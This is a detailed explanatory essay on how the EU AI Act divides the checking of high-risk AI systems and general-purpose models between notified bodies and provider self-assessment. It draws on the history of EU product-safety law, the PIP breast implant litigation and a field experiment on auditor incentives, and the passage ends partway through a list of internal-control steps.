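# Notified bodies and self-assessment in the EU AI Act: how high-risk systems and general-purpose models are checked

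## The ways the AI Act checks systems and models

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. The Act bans a short list of practices, sets strict requirements for uses of AI that lawmakers judged risky, imposes transparency duties on systems such as chatbots and deepfakes, and leaves the rest unregulated. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, cites an estimate from the time of the proposal that 85% of AI systems fall into this last group. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots.

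The AI Act requires an outside organisation, called a notified body, to certify some high-risk systems before anyone may sell them. For most other high-risk systems, the company that makes the system checks it. Companies that develop the most capable models also assess their own work and report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

### Systems and models

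The AI Act distinguishes between AI systems and general-purpose AI models. According to recital 97, one of the numbered explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. For example, a program that ranks job applicants' CVs for an employer is an AI system under the Act. It has an upload page, a scoring scheme, a screen for the recruiter and a language model that reads the CVs. The language model is a general-purpose AI model. It could also translate a contract or write computer code, and the firm that developed it may never have considered recruitment.

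Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many different applications. Since nobody can measure generality directly, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose, as a rule of thumb, if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, images or video. Some models that meet these criteria are not general-purpose, and some that don't meet them are.

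According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the provisions on systems depend on the context of use, while the provisions on models apply whatever the eventual use. If the language model from the example is used in a recipe app, the developer's duties for the model stay the same. The recipe app carries few duties or none, whereas the CV ranker carries many.

Most of these duties fall on the provider, which is the company, public body or individual that develops a system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A provider can be based outside the EU and can offer its product for free. In the hiring example, the firm that develops the model and the firm that sells the ranking program are both providers. The employer uses the program, so the Act calls it a "deployer". If one company develops both the model and the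 ranking program, it takes on both sets of duties.

### High-risk systems and systemic-risk models

A high-risk AI system is one to which the Act's strict requirements apply, and there are two ways to become one.

One way the Act checks AI systems is through product safety law. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and those laws already require an outside assessment of the product. The Commission gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. The AI Omnibus, a regulation of July 2026 that amended the Act, narrowed this rule. In the version on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, AI that serves only convenience, automation or performance optimisation no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

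The other way a system can be high-risk is through the list of uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses listed within each area count. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams, or rates the credit of loan applicants. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider specifies. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* sets out two questions to settle before any classification: whether the software is an AI system, and what its intended purpose is. The provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation count as evidence of that purpose.

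Annex III covers three kinds of biometric system. The first is remote biometric identification, which means picking people out by comparing their faces or voices with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. The other two are certain systems that sort people into categories by biometric data, and systems that infer emotions. The annex does not list face recognition as such. A phone that checks whether a face belongs to its owner performs verification, a one-to-one comparison that the European Commission does not class as high-risk. The Commission does give software that searches a broadcaster's archive for the faces of selected public figures as an example of a high-risk system.

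The Act has a separate category for systemic-risk models, which are general-purpose AI models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or whose impact is equivalent. It presumes such capabilities once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the rule-of-thumb threshold for general-purpose models. Using 2024 figures, the Commission estimated that a training run of that size costs tens of millions of euros. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can also argue that its model is less capable than the Act presumes. The Commission can designate a model as systemic-risk even if it falls below the threshold.

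### Conformity assessment and its vocabulary

Conformity assessment is the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements, which include risk management, data governance, event logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The definition in Article 3 covers only high-risk AI systems, so a general-purpose model never undergoes a conformity assessment, however capable it is. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the July 2026 amendments did not change this definition.

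Under Annex VI, the provider carries out the assessment alone, a procedure the Act calls internal control. The alternative for systems on the Annex III list is Annex VII, under which a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has designated for this work. It is called "notified" because the national authority notifies the Commission and the other member states of the designation. The EU had used these bodies for decades to check products such as medical devices before it used them for AI. A provider may choose any notified body, except for systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities or for EU institutions. For those systems, a public supervisor called the market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

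After a successful assessment by either procedure, the provider draws up a declaration of conformity, registers the system in an EU database where the Act requires it, and affixes the CE marking, which also appears on toys and kettles. The marking is the provider's own statement that the system conforms, not a public authority's approval.

The Act's requirements are general, so a provider who reads that a system needs human oversight will want to know how much and what kind. Harmonised standards supply this technical detail. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and the Commission then cites them in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but a provider who does so gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

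For biometric systems, standards also help determine who does the assessment. Under Article 43, the provider of a high-risk biometric system may choose between internal control and a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which the Commission can adopt as a substitute for standards. The provider must use a notified body if neither is available or if it has applied a standard only in part. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management, with the others still in development. A firm that had to certify a remote identification system today would therefore probably have to use a notified body.

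### The three arrangements

| Arrangement | Who assesses | When | Must anyone approve before sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of a high-risk AI system | A notified body | Before sale, and again after a substantial modification | Yes, the notified body |
| Internal control of a high-risk AI system | The provider | Before sale, and again after a substantial modification | No |
| Self-assessment of a systemic-risk model | The provider, which reports to the AI Office | From development onwards, including after release | No, though the AI Office can take enforcement action |

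AI in regulated products mostly belongs in the top row, but it is checked through the assessment that product law already requires. Under recital 124, that assessment should also cover the AI Act's requirements, to spare manufacturers a duplicate procedure. A maker of surgical robots, for example, goes through a single procedure. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessment if it has followed all the relevant harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all of the Act's requirements for such systems. The AI Omnibus, officially the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), added that a manufacturer need not bring in an outside assessor merely because its product contains high-risk AI.

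A "substantial modification" is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A system that keeps learning after its sale can therefore change considerably without a new assessment, as long as the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them.

In most areas of Annex III, providers assess their own high-risk systems, though people often take "high-risk" to mean "independently certified". Article 43 prescribes internal control for seven of the eight areas and does not let providers choose the notified-body procedure in Annex VII instead. A firm that sells a CV ranker assesses its own product, as do firms that sell exam scoring or credit scoring. In recital 125, lawmakers wrote that providers should, as a general rule, carry out the assessment under their own responsibility, with biometrics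 as the only exception. They reasoned that existing certifiers' experience is in product safety and that the risks here are different in nature. They also wrote that limiting outside assessment was appropriate "at least in an initial phase". The Commission can extend it to the other seven areas without a new law, after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

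The AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models and can ask for their technical documentation, so self-assessment is not the absence of supervision that critics sometimes describe. Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers, which include fines, took effect on 2 August 2026, as EUbusiness reported. However, the AI Office does not issue a certificate that a provider must hold before release. Its knowledge of a model also starts, in large part, from what the provider has chosen to test and write down, which is a fair reason for concern. High-risk systems assessed through internal control can also be checked later, since the provider must keep its documentation for ten years and demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasonable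 request.

Model providers can show that they meet their duties by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025. Unlike a harmonised standard, the code does not give companies that follow it a presumption of conformity. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked the standards bodies for any standards on models.

As of December 2026, only the checks on general-purpose models are in operation. The rules for Annex III systems apply from December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2028.

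### Why certify the face-recognition system and not the model?

If a company builds a remote face-identification system on its own general-purpose model and has no full set of harmonised standards to follow, a notified body must certify the system. The model itself needs no certificate, even if it is one of the most capable in the world. Since the AI Omnibus, the AI Office has been responsible for certifying such a system when the same company provides both the model and the system, with some exceptions. The Office must entrust the work to a notified body acting on the Commission's behalf.

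Lawmakers required outside certification for some face-recognition systems but not for the most capable models, partly because they added the rules for models late. The Commission took the method of its 2021 proposal from product safety law, and the chapter on general-purpose models came in only during later negotiations between the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Severity of harm cannot fully explain the difference. Lawmakers defined systemic risk by its possible effects on public health, public security and society as a whole, and the Commission's examples include easier development of chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over autonomous models. These harms are at least as grave as any that a face-recognition system is likely to cause. The reasons in recital 125 do not explain the difference either, since they concern high-risk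 systems.

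## Notified bodies in EU product safety law, 1985 to 2020

The AI Act's method for checking high-risk systems comes from a reform that European ministers agreed in 1985 for goods such as machines and building materials. Notified bodies have worked under versions of it ever since, and their record is probably the best guide, though an imperfect one, to what outside certification of AI might achieve.

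### The New Approach

In the early 1980s the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, tried to open up trade by agreeing detailed technical rules for one product at a time. The British trade minister Paul Channon told MPs in March 1985 that this work had "proved disappointingly slow" (Hansard, 1985).

In its 1979 Cassis de Dijon judgment, the Court of Justice ruled that governments could keep out a product from another member state only to protect a few interests, such as health. Lawmakers therefore had to agree only on the requirements that protected those interests. According to the European Commission's *Evaluation of the New Legislative Framework* (2022), the judgment inspired the New Approach, under which EU product laws contain essential requirements and little else.

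Under the Council of the European Communities' *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* (1985), lawmakers set the essential requirements and leave the technical detail to standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC. A product that follows the resulting harmonised standards has a "presumption of conformity", meaning it is presumed to meet the requirements, and the AI Act uses the same arrangement. A manufacturer that doesn't follow the standards has to prove that its product meets the requirements. For toys, for example, the law requires that small parts not choke a young child. Under the standard, a loose part fails if it fits inside a cylinder of a set size.

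The ministers did not want outside certification to become routine. They let manufacturers choose between a third party's certificate, a third party's test results and their own declaration, though a law could narrow that choice for hazardous products. But if a product followed no standard, either because none existed or because the manufacturer had invented something new and preferred its own criteria, an independent body had to attest that it met the requirements. The AI Act's rule for biometric systems descends from this exception.

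National governments gave up most of their power to approve products before sale. They could still spot-check products on the market and withdraw a dangerous one, even if it had a valid certificate. A government that withdrew a product had to tell the Commission whether the fault lay in the product, how the manufacturer had applied a standard, or the standard itself.

This left open how the certifiers should work. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Resolution 90/C 10/01 of 21 December 1989* (1989) returned to the subject, and a 1993 decision set out standard procedures for conformity assessment. The European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) replaced the 1993 decision and stated that the existing criteria for notified bodies had not produced a uniformly high level of work across the EU. The 2008 Decision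 and a regulation on accreditation and market surveillance, passed on the same day, make up the New Legislative Framework.

The Decision is a template and puts no direct duties on manufacturers. Lawmakers copy its provisions into laws on particular products and should justify any departure from them. In 2022 the European Commission counted 23 laws that followed the template.

### The modules, from A to H

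The Decision gives lawmakers a set of procedures, called modules, to choose from. The European Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), a handbook on product law, describes eight modules, lettered A to H, some with variants. Module B covers only the design of a product, so it always comes with another module that covers production.

| Module | What the manufacturer does | What the notified body does | A product that may take this route |
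|---|---|---|---|
| A | Checks design and production alone | Nothing | An electric kettle |
| B + C | Submits its design, then checks production alone | Examines the design once | A bicycle helmet |
| B + D | Runs a quality system for production and final testing | Examines the design, then audits the system | A respirator mask |
| B + E | Runs a quality system for final testing only | Examines the design, then audits the system | An explosion-protected motor |
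| B + F | Keeps production in line with the approved design | Examines the design, then tests every product or a statistical sample | A shop's weighing scales |
| G | Builds a single item or a small series | Examines each item | A made-to-order boiler |
| H | Runs a quality system from design to final testing | Audits the system | A wireless router |
| H1 | As H, and submits its design | Audits the system and examines the design | A passenger lift |

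Under module A, the kettle maker compiles a technical file with drawings, a risk analysis, test reports and a list of the standards applied. It makes sure production matches the file, signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE marking on the kettle, and keeps the declaration and file for ten years. No outsider reads the file unless an authority asks for it.

Under Module B, a notified body examines the product's design. The helmet maker applies to one notified body, declares that it has not applied to another, and hands over the technical file and usually some specimens. The body checks that the specimens match the file. If the manufacturer used harmonised standards, the body tests whether it applied them correctly. If not, the body tests whether the manufacturer's own solution meets the essential requirements. It then issues a certificate for that type of helmet, or refuses and explains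 why. The manufacturer must report later changes that could affect conformity, and these need additional approval. The body also writes an evaluation report. Apart from its duties to the authorities, it may release the contents only if the manufacturer agrees, so somebody injured by a certified product would normally have no access to the report.

Once production begins, the notified body examines products under modules F and G, and audits the firm's quality system under D, E and H. A quality system is the firm's documented routines for making and testing its goods and, under H, for designing them. An auditor can approve it without testing a finished product. This suits a factory that makes thousands of identical items, and it works as long as the firm follows its routines and keeps honest records.

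Consumers often can't tell from the CE marking whether a notified body has checked a product. A notified body's number follows the marking only if the body took part in the production phase. The marking on a bicycle helmet therefore looks the same as the one on a kettle, even though a notified body has examined the helmet's design.

Article 4 of the Decision gives lawmakers four criteria for choosing among the modules. The module must suit the type of product and correspond to the type and degree of risk. Where outside assessment is compulsory, lawmakers must consider the manufacturer's need to have a choice between a quality system audit and product certification. They must also avoid procedures too burdensome for the risks involved. The European Commission adds two more criteria, the complexity of the design and the scale of production. It suggests module A for simple products that pose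 little risk, module B for complex or riskier products in mass production, and module G for small series.

These criteria tend to favour the lighter procedure. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that the manufacturer is best placed to carry out the assessment because it knows the design and production process in detail. The manufacturer also remains responsible for the product when a notified body is involved. But Article 4 does not set the level of risk above which module A is unsuitable, so lawmakers have to decide this again for each new law.

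The right module can also depend on standards. Under the toy directive of 2009, a manufacturer may use module A if it has applied harmonised standards covering all the relevant safety requirements. Otherwise, it must take its toy to a notified body for module B.

The Decision also contains a compromise between self-assessment and assessment by a notified body. The European Commission observes that the know-how for testing new and complex products often remains inside the manufacturer. That would also describe today's leading AI developers fairly well. For such cases, the variants A1, A2, C1 and C2 let an accredited in-house body test or check products. This body belongs to the manufacturer, but it must be separate from the people who design, make and sell the product, and must demonstrate the same competence and impartiality as an outside body.

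### Who appoints a notified body, and who pays it

An organisation that wants to become a notified body usually begins with accreditation, an official confirmation that it is competent. Each member state has a single national accreditation body. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), whose four authors work for the German accreditation body, describes these bodies as non-profit public authorities that assess and monitor the mostly private certifiers.

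The organisation then applies to its country's notifying authority and specifies the products and modules it wants to cover. A candidate without accreditation must provide other evidence of competence. If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object to an accredited candidate and two months for any other. A successful candidate receives an identification number and a place on NANDO, the Commission's public list.

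To keep notified bodies independent, the Decision bars them and their assessors from designing, making, selling, installing or using the products they assess, and from advising manufacturers on them. Each body must have competent staff for every kind of product it covers, carry liability insurance unless the state assumes liability, and keep what it learns confidential. It must tell the notifying authority about every certificate it refuses, restricts, suspends or withdraws. It must also share relevant information about negative results with other bodies that assess the same products, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to try one certifier after another.

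Supervision is mostly national. The notifying authority monitors the body and restricts, suspends or withdraws its status if it fails to meet the requirements. The European Commission investigates doubts about a body's competence, but must ask the member state to act. The Commission also advises against market surveillance authorities, which check products after sale, serving as notified bodies. The AI Act departs from this advice for police and migration systems.

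The manufacturer may choose any notified body in any member state that covers its product, and it pays for the assessment. The European Commission calls this a service to manufacturers in an area of public interest, and the interests of manufacturers and the public can conflict. Under the Decision, the pay of a body's top managers and assessors must not depend on how many assessments they carry out or on the results. This removes the most obvious incentive for individual assessors to be lenient, but the firm still loses a client if the manufacturer goes elsewhere. Jacobs and colleagues report that scholars have criticised the AI Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the companies they assess.

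### The PIP breast implants

The best-known failure of the system involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants. The US newspaper The Republic reported that hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received PIP's implants, and that the scandal began in 2010 after doctors noticed that the implants ruptured unusually often. That year, French authorities established that PIP had filled implants with industrial silicone. PIP had hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier, as its notified body.

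Breast implants had been in the highest risk class for medical devices since 2003. Under the procedure PIP used, which resembled module H1, TÜV had to examine the design dossier, audit the quality system and inspect the factory periodically. None of these tasks would by itself show that the factory used a different gel from the one in the dossier. TÜV visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined.

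Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had checked the delivery notes and invoices. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court held that certification existed to satisfy the conditions for selling devices, not to protect patients, and that regular announced visits were enough unless something looked suspicious. Germany's highest civil court then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the medical device directive required of a notified body.

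In its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's records, although the directive allowed it to do so. But the body had to act with due diligence, and once it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations.

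The Court of Justice of the European Union also disagreed with the German appeal court about the purpose of certification. It said certification was meant to protect the people who use the devices. But this did not give patients a right to compensation under EU law. The directive required notified bodies to take out liability insurance but did not specify when they were liable, so the Court of Justice left that question to national law.

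National courts disagreed on whether TÜV was liable. According to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, German courts had consistently ruled for TÜV before the case reached the EU Court of Justice, while a commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013 whether or not PIP had deceived it. TÜV had maintained that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants, as Medical Xpress reported in *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). An appeal court reversed the Toulon ruling in July 2015. About 1,700 women then faced having to repay their compensation, until France's highest court ordered a retrial, according to AP's *French Court Overturns Breast Implant Ruling*.

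In February 2021, judges in Aix-en-Provence ordered TÜV to compensate more than 13,000 women. They said TÜV should have noticed that the amount of gel PIP had bought from its only authorised supplier obviously didn't match the number of implants PIP had made, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). Two years later, the same court awarded 13 victims an average of €16,555 each, according to the victims' lawyers, cited in Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

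The French ruling exposes a gap in the European one. Under *Schmitt*, a notified body has to investigate once it has evidence of a problem, but at PIP the evidence was in the purchase records, which the body had no general duty to open. The judges in Aix evidently thought a diligent auditor might have opened them anyway, though an auditor who didn't could cite the text of the directive in their defence.

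The case matters for AI because, as Jacobs and colleagues note, the AI Act's notified-body procedure largely mirrors module H1. A provider that tested one version of its system and sold another would therefore pose a similar problem. We can't infer from a single fraud how often notified bodies fail, though, and PIP would presumably have signed a false declaration under module A as well. Outside certification may have made matters worse by giving surgeons and patients false confidence, but the court rulings don't establish that.

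### Stricter rules and a shortage of certifiers

Lawmakers responded with the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. It requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test device samples, which closes part of the gap that *Schmitt* left. It also tightened the requirements for notified bodies and made every existing body apply for designation again.

Many devices needed new certificates at the same time, and there were too few notified bodies to issue them. When the Commission proposed longer deadlines in January 2023, it counted 36 notified bodies designated under the regulation. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and the bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. Almost 23,000 certificates under the old directives were still valid, and about 17,000 of them would expire in the first five months of 2024. The bodies estimated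 that they could issue around 7,000 new certificates by then.

In March 2023, the Parliament and the Council extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others. They feared that hospitals would otherwise lose devices they relied on. The Commission put the blame partly on the notified bodies and partly on manufacturers, many of which had been slow to prepare for the new requirements.

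The figures show how long it takes to build certifying capacity, even in a field with decades of experience and established firms, but they don't measure whether the new certificates are better than the old ones. A regulator that makes certification stricter and compulsory should expect a queue, and there would later be a shortage of certifying capacity under the AI Act too. Regulators facing such a queue are under pressure to postpone or relax the rules, because the alternative is to take useful products off the market.

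### An experiment on who pays the auditor

The PIP case suggests that certifiers may go easy on the companies that pay them, but it doesn't prove it, since TÜV may have been deceived. The best evidence comes from pollution control in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment in the state of Gujarat, which required certain industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report the results to the regulator. The plants chose and paid their auditors, as manufacturers do with notified bodies.

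The researchers randomly assigned about half of the 473 plants in the sample to a new arrangement. These plants no longer chose their auditor. Instead, the researchers allocated one at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff went back to repeat a random selection of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants carried on as before.

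Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution. In the repeat measurements, 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which is hard to explain by honest error. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. Plants also cut their pollution in response, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average.

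This is strong evidence that how auditors are hired and paid can corrupt their results, and that a regulator can reduce the problem. It is directly relevant to notified bodies, since the Decision's rule on assessors' pay still lets the manufacturer choose the certifier. The European system differs in important ways, however, because its bodies face accreditation and can lose their status, and a large certifier has a reputation to protect across many industries. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it can't cleanly separate the effect of the central pool from that of the repeat measurements.

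The larger difficulty for AI is that the Gujarat auditors were measuring a physical quantity against a numerical limit, so someone else could repeat the measurement and catch a false report. Whether an AI system has adequate human oversight is a matter of judgment, and two certifiers could honestly disagree. Random allocation and a central pool would still remove the certifier's incentive to please the client, but the repeat measurements, which did much to make lying risky, would be harder to copy.

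The experiment also did not compare outside assessment with self-assessment, since every plant had an outside auditor. Accident rates for products on the European market would not show which works better either. Lawmakers require notified bodies to assess the more dangerous products, so certified products could have more accidents than self-declared ones even if certification worked well.

### What the method presupposes

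In its 1985 resolution, the Council of the European Communities restricted its method to areas where lawmakers could separate essential requirements from manufacturing specifications and where standardisation was feasible. The ministers also looked for product groups similar enough to share requirements. They thought the method made little sense where protecting the public would mean writing many specifications into the law, so they gave priority to safety over health.

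Their method also depends on the product being defined. A certificate under module B covers a particular type, and the manufacturer then has to show that each item it sells matches that type. This is straightforward for a helmet, which does not change after it leaves the factory. But software does change, and the European Commission asked in its evaluation whether the framework could cope with products that are updated or continue to learn after sale.

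An assessor also needs to know what the product is for. Under the 1985 resolution, a product must not endanger anyone when people install and maintain it properly and use it for its intended purpose, with some allowance for other foreseeable uses. This limits what the assessor has to test. Someone certifying a ladder, for example, tests whether it holds a person's weight but doesn't have to consider what happens if somebody uses it as a bridge.

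Finally, the people involved have to agree on how to test the product. Standards usually provide the tests, but the European Commission expects notified bodies to be able to certify products without them, and lawmakers are supposed to word the essential requirements precisely enough to make this possible. An engineer can assess an unusual boiler from what is known about steel and pressure, but a certifier has much less established knowledge to use when deciding whether a system that ranks CVs is accurate enough, and for which groups of applicants.

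The CV ranker's provider can at least state its purpose. A general-purpose model fits product safety law less well, because it has no single purpose and its developer may keep training it after release. No agreed set of tests could show that it is safe for every use.

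## How the 2021 proposal divided high-risk AI between notified bodies and self-assessment

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed to regulate AI by the method it had long used for machines and toys. Its draft law, *Laying Down Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), set requirements for high-risk AI systems and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. But the Commission also wanted the law to protect fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, which certifiers of boilers and lifts had rarely needed to consider. It therefore had to decide which systems notified bodies should check and which ones providers should check on their own.

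### The options

The Commission compared five options in an impact assessment, the study that accompanies its major proposals. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal reviewer, gave the study a positive opinion on its second review, in *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for artificial intelligence*.

| Option | AI it would cover | Cost of compliance, 2025 | Cost of verification, 2025 |
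|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A voluntary label | Whatever providers submit | Up to €3 billion | None |
| 2. Separate laws for particular uses | Uses that have caused concern | No estimate | No estimate |
| 3. One law for high-risk AI | 5% to 15% of applications | €100 million to €500 million | About €100 million |
| 3+. Option 3, with voluntary codes for other AI | The same, plus providers that join a code | €100 million to €3 billion | Slightly over €100 million |
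| 4. One law for all AI | Everything | About €3 billion | €1 billion to €3 billion |

A label would have left out any provider that didn't want one. Separate laws could have fitted each use more closely, but the Commission expected them to arrive only after problems had appeared, and to contradict each other. A law for all AI would have protected people most fully, at a high cost to many harmless applications. The Commission chose option 3+. (Its voluntary codes have nothing to do with the later Code of Practice for general-purpose models.)

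The Commission then considered who should assess high-risk systems before sale. It could have left every assessment to the provider or sent every system to a notified body. It also considered dividing systems by the type of risk. AI that could injure people would keep product-style assessment, while providers of AI that threatens rights would only have to document their systems, and users would manage more of the risk. The Commission rejected this division because design decisions affect rights as well as safety, and because existing fundamental rights law already bound users but left gaps for the companies that build the systems.

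The 2021 proposal combined notified bodies with self-assessment. AI in products would go through the assessment the product already needed. Systems for remote biometric identification in public places would go to a notified body unless the provider had followed harmonised standards. Providers would assess everything else on the high-risk list themselves.

### What outside assessment would cost

The cost figures come from the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which outside consultants helped to write. They are for an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop, and are based on estimates of the staff time each requirement would take. Meeting the data requirements would cost €2,763, documentation €4,390 and information for users €3,627, or nearly €11,000 in all. The Commission assumed that firms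 already did about a third of this work, which left €6,000 to €7,000 per system. A firm that did not yet test its system properly for accuracy and robustness would have to spend another €10,733.

Providers would also pay the notified body's fees. The Commission expected an auditor to charge €1,000 to €2,000 a day for examining the provider's quality management system, with a shorter audit every year afterwards. Reviewing the technical documentation would take 1 to 2.5 days per system and cost €3,000 to €7,500. By comparison, the Commission put the conformity assessment of a laptop at about €25,000. I expect real fees to be higher, because two days may be enough to read a technical file but seems very short for judging whether a face-recognition system works equally well for everyone.

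Cost doesn't fully explain why the Commission didn't require notified bodies to review most high-risk systems. Having them review every AI system in Europe would have cost €1 billion to €3 billion. The Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of systems would be high-risk, so reviewing all of those would have cost €50 million to €450 million by its own figures. It expected reviews of the narrower group it chose to cost about €100 million.

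These numbers are rough. The consultants assumed that high-risk systems made up 10% of investment in AI, and the European Commission acknowledged in the study that nobody knew the actual share. The study also warned that the upfront cost of assessment could keep small firms out of the market. In response, the Commission proposed that notified bodies would have to consider a firm's size when setting their fees.

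Some critics, including the US think tank ITIF, thought the whole law too expensive. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021), ITIF expected the requirements to be very expensive because the list of high-risk uses was long and the fines were high. The Commission regarded its own cost estimates as a theoretical maximum, since careful firms already did much of what the law would require. A provider has to meet the requirements whoever carries out the assessment, so ITIF's objection is a weak argument for self-assessment in particular.

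### The reasons for limiting it

The Commission explained in its impact assessment that its main reason for letting providers check their own systems was that AI regulation was at an early stage, the industry was changing quickly, and auditors were only beginning to acquire the necessary expertise. It thought full checks by the provider could work under those conditions if authorities supervised the market strictly afterwards.

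The Commission reasoned differently about AI in products. Notified bodies already examined many of these products, and the Commission wanted the new law to fit into that system without disrupting it. As a result, the division depends more on which institutions already existed than on how severe the harm could be.

The Commission acknowledged in the same impact assessment that notified bodies would be more effective than internal checks at protecting fundamental rights. It nevertheless proposed internal checks for nearly all the systems whose main risk is to fundamental rights. This is defensible if too few certifiers could do the work in 2021, but that argument depends on limited capacity and should weaken as certifiers learn.

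The European Commission's 2020 consultation on AI received 1,215 contributions but did not settle who should assess high-risk systems. Of the respondents, 62% wanted checks both before and after sale, 28% supported outside assessment of high-risk applications, and 21% supported self-assessment before sale. Businesses also preferred checks both before and after sale, but their second choice was self-assessment.

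The plan for biometric systems depended on standards. The Commission assumed that a large set of standards could be ready within three to four years, in time for the new rules. By 2026, lawmakers had acknowledged delays, according to EUR-Lex.

The adopted Act gives similar reasons to the 2021 proposal, with some changes. In the draft recitals, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206* (2021), the Commission cited certifiers' more extensive experience in product safety and made an exception to self-assessment only for remote biometric identification. The final version, in the European Commission's *Recital 125*, opens with a new sentence saying that because high-risk systems are complex and carry risks, it is important to develop an adequate procedure that involves notified bodies. The old reasoning follows after a "However", and the exception now covers biometrics in general.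 Parliament and Council evidently saw outside assessment as something to work towards. Neither version sets an end date for the "initial phase" of limited outside assessment.

### Finding the right procedure

A provider has to know whether its system is high-risk before it can choose a procedure. The Commission had considered letting providers judge this from general criteria but rejected the idea because it would leave firms with too much legal uncertainty. Lawmakers partly restored it in Article 6(3) of the adopted Act, which exempts a system on the Annex III list from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm. Jacobs and colleagues list the main cases as systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve something a person has already finished, or prepare an assessment without materially influencing the decision. The provider decides whether the exemption applies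 and must document its judgment. Systems that profile people don't qualify.

A high-risk system follows one of three routes in Article 43, which cover products, biometrics and the other seven areas of Annex III. These routes date from 2021, but lawmakers changed some details. The biometric route originally covered only remote identification, and lawmakers extended it to systems that categorise people or infer their emotions. They also addressed standards that the European Commission publishes with a restriction. According to the Commission, the provider needs a notified body for the restricted part.

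The European Commission had proposed making the assessment of banks' AI systems part of banking supervision, which would have involved a public authority. The adopted Article 43 contains no such rule, so a bank that develops its own credit-scoring system uses internal control like any other provider.

### Internal control: a hiring tool

A firm that has built a program to rank CVs, for example, must use internal control. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, and the firm can't claim the exemption in Article 6(3) because the program evaluates people from their personal data.

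The firm first needs a quality management system, which under Article 17 includes written procedures for testing, managing data and risks, reporting serious incidents and monitoring the program after sale. It also needs technical documentation describing the program's purpose, design, training data and performance. Under the EU AI Act's *Annex VI*, the firm then takes three steps:

1. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17.
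2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the program meets the Act's requirements.
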